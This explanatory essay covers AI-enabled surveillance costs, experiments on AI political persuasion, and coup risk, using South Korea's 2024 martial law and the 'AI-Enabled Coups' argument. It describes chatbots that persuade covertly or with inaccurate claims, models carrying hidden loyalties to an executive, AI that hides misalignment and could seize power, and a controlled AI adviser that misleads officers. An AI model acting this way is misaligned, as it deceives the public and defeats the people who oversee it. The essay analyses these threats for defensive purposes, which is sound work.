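In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, explained why the company cared about information the government could already buy. Each record reveals little, but powerful AI can combine the records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. For example, ordinary software can link a phone to its probable owner by finding the only person who lives where the phone is at night and works where it is during the day. A language model could combine this with the person's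 posts and the websites they read, and describe their politics, friends and worries.

Until recently, agencies held far more of these records than they used. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in its memo that its staff had searched Americans' location data five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. If the agency relaxed its own rules, a model could search the records of everyone in the database without a change in the law.

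Anthropic's position also had a gap. According to the same press report, the company was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* points out that surveillance under Section 702 of that law targets foreigners but also collects Americans' communications, which the government claims the right to search without a warrant.

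According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a clause added to the contract on 2 March bans deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, explicitly including through purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety software, which it says lets it verify that the Department keeps to the terms. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken the clause. An analyst looking for foreigners in a data set that mostly covers Americans could claim that any monitoring of the Americans was accidental.

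### What it would cost to read everything

AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, as Sania and colleagues note, and a rough calculation gives a sense of how much. Suppose a country has 300 million people, each of whom sends, receives or posts 10,000 tokens of text a day, and a cheap model costs $0.10 per million tokens it reads, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did in 2025. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and 10,000 of them make about 7,500 English words, more than most people write in a day.

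The country then produces 3 trillion tokens a day, and reading them costs $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year. Having the model also write a 200-token note on every person every day, at $0.40 per million tokens, would add about $9 million a year. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly a thousand times that total.

The table shows the yearly cost of reading for other amounts of text and other prices, since both could be very different. More capable models cost more, and transcripts of calls and meetings would add a lot of text.

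| Tokens per person per day | At $0.10 per million tokens | At $1 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $11 million | $110 million | $550 million |
| 10,000 | $110 million | $1.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 100,000 | $1.1 billion | $11 billion | $55 billion |

Computing capacity would not be an obstacle in the basic case, which needs about 90 trillion tokens a month. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1,300 trillion a month.

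The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, a country of 300 million would need about 1.7 million staff. At $100,000 each per year, they would cost $167 billion, about 1,500 times as much as the cheap model. At $50,000 each, they would still cost about 760 times as much. Even the most expensive case in the table costs less than this staff would.

The human staff would also read far less. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, the daily text of 16 people. If all 1.7 million employees did this seven days a week, they could read the text of about 9% of the population. Reading everyone's would take nearly 19 million people. The Stasi's officers also did many other things, such as recruiting informers and interrogating suspects, which the $110 million doesn't cover.

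### What the calculation leaves out

A government has to obtain the text before a model can read it. Public posts are easy to collect, and brokers sell locations and browsing records, but most private messages are held by the companies that carry them. American agencies generally need a court order or a warrant to get the contents. In China, most people use Tencent's app WeChat, which has no end-to-end encryption, and the police can demand messages from Tencent.

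End-to-end encryption means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. WhatsApp and Signal use it, so a state that taps the network or orders the company to hand over its records can't read the messages, though it may still learn who contacted whom and when. To read them, it has to get into one of the phones, for instance by seizing it or installing spyware, which takes effort for each target. A state that controls every device on sale can avoid having to break into each phone, as North Korea does with phones that take screenshots of whatever their owners read. Language models also can't read conversations that people have in person and nobody records.

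Even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people if used to find something rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting an attack, and a model flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. In a country of 300 million, it would flag about 2,970 of the 3,000 plotters, along with about 3 million innocent people.

At 99.9% accuracy, about one flagged person in 100 would be a plotter, and at 99.99% about one in 11. Running a second 99% accurate test on everyone the first one flagged would also bring the figure to one in 11, but only if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. They would probably be related, because both tests might well flag a novelist who researches bombs or a teenager who makes violent jokes.

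Somebody then has to check the flags. If one officer needs a week for each case, 3 million cases would keep 60,000 officers busy for a year. The FBI has fewer than 40,000 employees, most of whom do other work. Using a model to check the flags would save labour, but it would work from much the same text that caused the false alarms.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a government that wants to find ordinary critics, because critics are so common. If 20% of people oppose the government and say so in private messages, the same 99% accurate model would flag about 62 million people, and 96% of them would be real opponents. No police force could question them all. The government could arrest a few organisers and leave the rest alone, or it could impose penalties that need no officers, such as blocking promotions or travel permits by computer.

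Current AI is already capable and cheap enough to read and summarise whatever text a government can get hold of, and to link much of it to particular people. Getting the text still depends on companies, courts and encryption, and checking suspicions and making arrests still takes many willing people. AI's ability to read messages may matter most in countries where the police can already demand anyone's, because a shortage of people to read them was one of the few things that kept most messages there private.

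## Persuasion at the scale of a society: what the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found

A government that could change its critics' minds would not need to find and arrest them. Several large experiments since 2025 have measured how well AI changes minds. In written conversations with paid volunteers, it now persuades better than champion debaters do. Outside these experiments, AI has had little visible effect, and the history of propaganda suggests that rulers gain more from controlling what people hear than from arguing well.

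### What a conversation with a chatbot does to opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told which side to argue for, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points further towards that side than people who had no such conversation. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later.

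Models persuaded best when they used a lot of facts. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. So the detailed personal records that surveillance produces would add little to a ruler's ability to persuade, at least with the methods tested so far. Larger models did better, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But a small model that can run on a laptop roughly matched GPT-4o after the researchers added a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. A ruler's opponents could build a similar system if they were free to.

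Across all the experiments, fact-checking software rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI on voters during real campaigns. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who got the Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who got the Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) estimate that the effect in the American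 experiment was about four times that of traditional political advertisements.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points, and about one respondent in ten changed their voting intention. In the United States, about one in 25 did so, and a third of the effect remained after a month. The experiments measured stated intentions, not votes, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

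### AI against debaters and canvassers

A skilled person is harder for AI to out-persuade than an advertisement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, 19 professional canvassers, and the top tenth of the 1,154 people who had entered an online persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

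| Persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even then, none of them clearly matched the AI.

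AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without them. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

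AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the last of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the conversations that change opinions most are not always the ones that lead people to act. Rulers care mostly about how people act, so results on opinions may overstate or understate how much AI could help them.

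When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The people in all these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

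Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The gap was slightly smaller on a finer scale of attitudes, where the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one.

Covert argument may have had so little effect because people seldom asked about economic policy, or because a chatbot that has to hide its aim can't argue forcefully. A ruler could reduce the first problem by slanting answers on hundreds of subjects, but users would then be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open political argument.

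### Why so little of this has reached elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a large, uncontrolled test of AI persuasion. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, more than 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican advertising should have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

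This is weak evidence, since Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The advertisements were also videos, often deliberately absurd, rather than conversations. The few campaigns that used chatbots to text voters are a better comparison. Tadepalli cites one in which only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who did, 10% to 20% kept texting for an hour or more, far longer than in the experiments. AI can evidently hold the attention of people who like to argue about politics, but there are few of them.

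Foreign governments have had the same difficulty. Three groups of China-linked accounts on the social network X drew attention mostly from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Researchers quoted by CNA warn that some operations may have escaped notice, and the successful ones would be the hardest to spot.

AI makes persuasion cheaper, which is useful to a campaign but does not amount to a new kind of power, because attention is scarce and reaching people still costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates getting a person to receive a message from getting them to accept it. It estimates that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using ordinary campaign methods (reported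 in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*).

Rivals can also undo a message's effect by correcting it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase.

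### One campaign, then two

The gap between an experiment and an election is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and campaign A texts all of them with a chatbot a month before the vote. If 2% reply, one in ten of those changes sides, and 30% of the changes last until election day, the campaign gains

10,000,000 × 2% × 10% × 30% = 6,000 votes,

or 0.06% of the electorate. This is generous, because it assumes that everyone who replies has a full conversation.

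The table adds a rival, campaign B. In the last two rows, B is assumed to rely on volunteers who are half as persuasive as AI, which is roughly how persuasive the canvassers were.

| What campaign B does | Votes A gains | Votes B gains | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Uses the same chatbot and reaches as many people | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Uses volunteers and reaches as many people | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
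| Uses volunteers and reaches three times as many people | 6,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 |

Better persuasion helps A only if B can't reach as many voters. Suppose A bans B, controls a chatbot that 60% of voters use, and has it argue with each user often enough to keep the effect from fading. A would gain 10,000,000 × 60% × 10% = 600,000 votes, a hundred times as many as before, even though the chatbot is no more persuasive. Wider reach accounts for a factor of 30, and keeping the effect from fading accounts for the rest.

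If A argued only covertly and moved one user in a hundred, as in the eight-week experiment, it would gain 60,000 votes. That is still ten times what the open texting campaign achieved, and enough to decide a close election. The weakest effect in these experiments could therefore matter more than the strongest if the owner of a popular chatbot produced it.

It is not known whether repetition sustains an effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. People might also grow tired of the argument, or stop using a chatbot that kept returning to politics.

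### Propaganda where the state controlled the media

The Nazis gained control of German radio within weeks in early 1933, after years in which it had broadcast against them, so it provides unusually good evidence of how control of a medium affects political support. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compares districts with better and worse reception. From 1929 the elected government broadcast political news in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air, and Nazi support grew more slowly where more people could listen. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations. By the March election, five weeks later, radio had raised Nazi support enough to offset its earlier negative effect.

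Joseph Goebbels had been running the party's propaganda since 1930, so it had not suddenly improved, but the Nazis now controlled the radio transmitters. They also controlled the police, who were arresting the party's opponents. Those arrests took place in districts with poor reception too, so they can't easily explain the difference between districts.

Even under a monopoly, radio's effect depended heavily on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews, but mainly in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts backfired.

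Schools and youth organisations had a longer-lasting effect. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to show that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The effect was again strongest where antisemitism had already been common. A regime that controls what children learn can evidently shape some beliefs for half a century after it falls, whereas the effect of a conversation with AI mostly fades within a year.

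A monopoly is also valuable because even one independent source can greatly weaken its influence. Before Russia's parliamentary election of 1999, NTV was the only national television channel the government did not control, and about a quarter of Russians could not receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) that access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points. The state took control of the channel through the gas company Gazprom in 2001.

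But people do not always use the alternatives they have. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free software for getting round China's internet censorship. Nearly half never activated it, and almost none of the others used it to read foreign news. Students started reading foreign news regularly only after the researchers encouraged them for a few months with quizzes that paid for correct answers about foreign reporting. They kept reading after the payments stopped and became more critical of the government. Censorship can therefore be effective without blocking everything, as long as most people see no reason to look for what is blocked.

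Control of the media has not been enough to save a regime whose people could see its failures for themselves. In 1989 Romania's government controlled every broadcaster in the country, but people could still see that their shops were empty. In Hungary, Orbán's allies owned much of the press, but he still lost when his opponents campaigned in person.

### When the channel is a chatbot

A chatbot could give its owner more control than radio gave Goebbels, because it answers each question privately and people increasingly use it to look things up. Researchers from Cornell and other universities asked 2,500 people to write about subjects such as the death penalty with help from an AI deliberately biased towards one side. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, their opinions moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias before or afterwards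 made no difference.

A more specific warning may work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants first saw a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, along with the exact instructions it had been given. The notice made the chatbot less persuasive. Democracies could require such notices, but a ruler who used a chatbot for propaganda would have no reason to allow them.

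Safeguards in the model itself can also help. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But these safeguards depend on whoever controls the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could still influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

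For now, competition limits this, because someone who suspects one company's chatbot of bias can put the same question to another's. The models also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies and found that together they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

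### How AI companies define a dangerous level

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous abilities it would track. A model would reach the "high" level if it could persuade as well as a world-class expert, and the "critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that remained at the high level after safety measures. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through measures such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

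AI that beats champion debaters would seem to meet OpenAI's old definition of "high". OpenAI had expected the wide availability of such a model to distort nearly every part of civil society, and this has not happened. That partly supports its decision to drop the category, because the definition measured skill in a single exchange, which turned out to be a poor guide to influence. But the decision also left OpenAI without a public threshold of persuasive ability that would stop a release.

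Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the critical level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, Google concluded that the model had not reached this level.

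The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. The code explicitly covers attempts to target large populations. OpenAI signed it, so the company again has to consider this risk, at least in Europe.

DeepMind's definition and the European one both depend on the scale of the harm, which a test of the model alone can't measure. In the example above, a chatbot became a hundred times more influential without any change in its ability. To detect that, a regulator would also have to look at how many people rely on the same model, who can change its instructions and whether users have an alternative.

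### What it would take to hold a population

To replace force altogether, persuasion would have to work on nearly everybody. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. Suppose AI could win over opponents of a regime at the same rate, and the effect never faded. In a country of 50 million adults, 30% of whom oppose the government, the number of opponents would fall from 15 million to 7.8 million. To reduce it to 500,000, or 1% of adults, AI would have to convert about 97% of them.

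No experiment has come close to that, and progress looks slow. The most persuasive model in the 2025 study moved people by about 12 points, and the models of 2026 moved them by about 13 or 14, although AI became much better at other tasks over the same period. The two studies used different topics and control groups, so the comparison is rough. A much more capable AI might find methods of persuasion that work better than presenting many facts, but nothing in these results suggests that this will happen soon.

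A ruler who kept a police force would need much less persuasion. People who hide their opinions decide whether to protest partly by guessing how many others would join them, so convincing them that they are alone may be enough to stop them. Haifeng Huang found in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) that Chinese students who knew more of the government's propaganda were no happier with the political system, but they thought the government was stronger and were less willing to take part in dissent. AI could make critics believe they are alone by filling social media with invented supporters of the government, or by telling anyone who asks that few people share their complaint.

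AI can already write such messages well enough, so only the market position is missing. Most people would have to get their news and answers from systems under the same political control, and the ruler would have to make the alternatives hard to use. Several companies could supply these systems. China has many competing chatbots, but since 2023 all of them have had to uphold "core socialist values", and the leading American ones are not openly available there. Its government still pays for very large numbers of police and censors, so it evidently does not trust persuasion to replace them.

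## Replacing soldiers and officials: South Korea's failed martial law and the AI-enabled coup

A ruler who cannot persuade people has to force them, and force has always depended on soldiers and officials who obey. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea sent troops to stop parliament from meeting. Parliament met anyway because so many of the people involved stalled or refused, which machines that always followed orders would not have done.

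### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon's opponents controlled the National Assembly and had voted to cut his budget and begun to impeach his officials. He declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m., and a decree banned all activity by the Assembly and political parties. South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping members from voting. About 1,500 troops took part, with 107 vehicles and 12 helicopters, according to Defence Ministry data cited in Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*.

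The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, a translation of the judgment that later removed Yoon from office, sets out the main orders. Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief sealed off the Assembly. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had the military's counterintelligence service look for party leaders to arrest. Yoon told the special forces to break down the door and pull out the people inside. Soldiers also entered the election commission, took the duty officers' phones and photographed its computers, because Yoon suspected electoral fraud.

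Officers delayed or refused many of the orders they received. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the helicopters fly over Seoul because nobody would clearly explain why they were coming. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40 p.m., about 40 minutes late. When the counterintelligence commander ordered a search of the election commission's servers, all seven lawyers in his legal office objected. One army corps sent no troops after its legal director called the order illegal, although other corps did. Three days later, the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, told lawmakers that he had withheld live ammunition and told his soldiers not to drag anyone out (The Washington Times, 2024).

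Civilians slowed the operation too. According to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025), thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers climb over the Assembly's walls. At 1:02 a.m. the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and the troops soon withdrew.

Yoon could have ignored the vote, as a South Korean president did in 1952 (I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*). One officer later testified that Yoon told a commander to keep trying to enter the building even if the vote passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law two or three more times (Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). But the troops were leaving, and his cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

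### Heroes and defendants

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously in April 2025. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*, a translated summary of that judgment, the court thought he had meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time but had decided to use force only two days beforehand. The court called the preparations crude, so a better-prepared plot might have succeeded with the same soldiers.

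Yoon says he only wanted to warn the opposition. An appeals court will rule on his insurrection case on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)). On 4 December 2026, the same court cut his sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). Prosecutors have indicted 75 people in all (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*). Courts have so far acquitted 15 of the 56 charged with insurrection.

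Early accounts had praised some of the 75. Kwak was sentenced to nine years in prison in September 2026 for sending his troops to the Assembly (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)). The police chief testified that he had decided not to carry out the order to arrest lawmakers, but he had blockaded their building, and a court sentenced him to 12 years.

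Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received a medal in 2025 for telling his troops not to cross a bridge to the Assembly, but prosecutors charged him with insurrection in August 2026. They say his commander ordered him at 12:43 a.m. to have the lawmakers removed, according to Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행*. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내부고발’ 홍장원, ‘회군 지시’ 조성현 재판행* reports that at 1:04, two minutes after the vote, he was still telling a unit near the bridge that its job was to drag everyone out. At 1:20 he told the unit that something was wrong and that it should wait.

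Prosecutors conclude that Cho changed course because the vote had passed. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and gave deliberately passive orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. An earlier special counsel had largely accepted his account, and his trial has just begun.

### Why one refusal leads to another

If the prosecutors are right, Cho acted more like the officers in the political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) than like a hero. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in Ghana's coups. He argues that most officers want to avoid fighting each other or ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect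 the others to do. Plotters win by making their victory look inevitable, which is why they often seize the radio station first.

Suppose an officer values promotion after a successful coup at 10 and prison after a failed one at −30. If he refuses to join, he loses his job when the coup succeeds, which he values at −10, and gets a medal when it fails, which he values at 10. With a chance of success *p*, joining is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth −10*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Joining is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so an officer who puts the chance at 70% obeys and one who puts it at 60% stalls. A vote of 190 to 0 could easily lower an officer's estimate by that much, even if he cared nothing for the constitution.

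Singh's cases were mostly attempts by soldiers to overthrow a government, whereas Yoon was already president. But his officers faced the same choice, and delays gave them more time to see how things were going. The helicopters' 40-minute delay gave officers this extra time and also let lawmakers get inside.

Obedient machines would affect whether human soldiers join a coup, even if they replaced only part of the army. Suppose the capital has ten battalions, and a coup's chance of success equals the share of them that join. If all ten are human, nobody joins when everyone expects the others to refuse. If machines replace seven, the coup has at least a 70% chance even if every human battalion refuses, so the three human battalions join as well. If machines replace only five, the human officers could still stop the coup by refusing together.

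### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They assume AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other skills useful for seizing power. It could also control robots that fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond what existed then, though many researchers thought it plausible within five to ten years. AI has since overtaken human experts at persuasion, one of the skills on their list, at least in written conversations.

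Davidson and colleagues argue that a head of state could use such AI to replace people with systems loyal to one person. This may not look like a plot. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers, and its president insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have their obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but never decide what they should do when the two conflict. Yoon was also commander-in-chief, and the constitution gave him the power to declare martial law. Robots trained this way might have accepted his order to clear the chamber as lawful.

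People would still have to maintain the robots, and they could refuse. Their refusal would matter more after a coup than during it. Yoon's attempt was over in six hours, and charged batteries and working radios would have lasted that long. A strike by technicians would take days or weeks to disable a robot army. It could still bring down a ruler who had seized power but had not yet automated repairs, just as striking oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income.

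AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or ministry while really serving someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive of a leading AI company would most likely be responsible, since the loyalty could pass from one generation of its models to the next and eventually reach the systems the company sells to the military. Existing examples of deceptive AI are basic and easy to discover, but nobody knows whether detection methods will keep pace as models improve.

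Davidson and colleagues accept that visibly misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue the goals its developers intended, would deter coup plotters. But AI that hid its misalignment would not deter them, and might take power from them after the coup. Hidden loyalties also create a risk for plotters that ordinary obedience does not, because if auditors cannot tell whom a system really serves, the plotters may not be able to either.

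A small group could also stage a coup without AI inside the army if it alone had access to the most capable AI systems. It might break into other people's military systems, build weapons in secret with no employees to report it, or influence human officers directly. Davidson and colleagues describe an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters who controlled the adviser could have it tell every officer at once that the coup had broad support and had already succeeded. In Singh's terms, this would be far more effective than seizing a radio station, because each officer would take the message for confidential advice.

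Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still compete closely in late 2026, which makes it harder for any one of them to gain such an advantage. But Davidson and colleagues worry that rising costs, a government takeover or AI that speeds up its own development could leave one project far ahead. Competition also offers little protection against a president who controls the armed machines. If Yoon had sent robots, South Korea's lawmakers might have been unable to keep them out of parliament, even with AI as capable as his.

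### How much of the work could AI do in 2026?

Davidson and colleagues argue that a small force could be enough for a coup, because past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Yoon's 1,500 troops, about one for every 34,000 South Koreans, were sent to control one or two buildings, and holding a country takes far more people. A ruler who wanted to rule without anyone's willing cooperation would have to automate officials' desk work, then policing, and finally enough armed force to hold the whole country.

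AI is closest to replacing desk work. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can already do much of an official's daily reading, drafting and checking. They are less reliable when a task is open-ended and nobody can easily check the result. In December 2025, the Pentagon gave about three million military staff, civilians and contractors access to chatbots through its GenAI.mil site, starting with Google's Gemini. Such tools mostly help officials rather than replace them.

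But a leader needs to replace only the officials who might block an order. The seven lawyers who objected to the search of the election servers made up one small office, and a commander with a compliant AI system could have asked the system for a legal opinion instead. As long as the law requires a person's signature, however, that person can refuse to sign. This threshold therefore depends on rules as well as on what AI can do, and a government could cross it by dropping the signature requirement.

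Policing is further from automation. Software can find a suspect, as it does in Xinjiang, but officers still have to make the arrest. That can mean restraining a person who struggles without killing them, then getting them down the stairs and past their neighbours. Humanoid robots are still mostly in trials in factories and warehouses, where the work is repetitive and nobody resists. Their limited skill is a bigger obstacle than their cost. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

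Killing is easier to automate than arresting. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman with explosives, but no robot could have handcuffed him. This difference would have mattered in Seoul, where Yoon wanted the lawmakers out of the chamber. If he had had armed drones but no willing soldiers, he could have threatened to kill the lawmakers but could not have had them physically removed. Killing them might have turned many of his own supporters against him.

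Holding a hostile country would take a much larger force. A US Army manual from 2006 suggested at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents when fighting an insurgency. For South Korea's roughly 52 million people, that is just over a million, more than twice the size of its armed forces. A ruler might manage with far fewer, because most populations do not take up arms and good surveillance would reduce the need for personnel. Even half that number would still be hundreds of times the force Yoon used.

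Armies have automated parts of this work. In December 2024, Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. Some drones can now guide themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal, and systems such as Israel's Lavender propose targets. People still launch, recharge and repair the machines, and no army is publicly known to have a force of machines that could control a city for weeks without human help. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the best AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

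If one technician could maintain 20 robots, a million robots would need 50,000 technicians. That is a small fraction of a human army, but still too many for a ruler to know personally, and some of them could sabotage the machines or sell them to a rival. The technicians would become part of the ruling coalition. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, and technicians could remove a ruler in the same way until machines could also do the repairs.

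A group could therefore seize power with partly automated forces well before it could keep power without people. Davidson and colleagues fear that it would use the time in between to replace even its own supporters with AI, which might make its rule permanent. But those supporters would have reason to fear being replaced, and some would still have the means to resist.

### Rules, shared control and audits

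Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Davidson and colleagues want them to train models to refuse to help with coups too. Under their proposal, AI would follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into models or get round a company's security. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a fuller case for AI that obeys the law in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which warns against "AI henchmen" that serve their employers without regard for the law.

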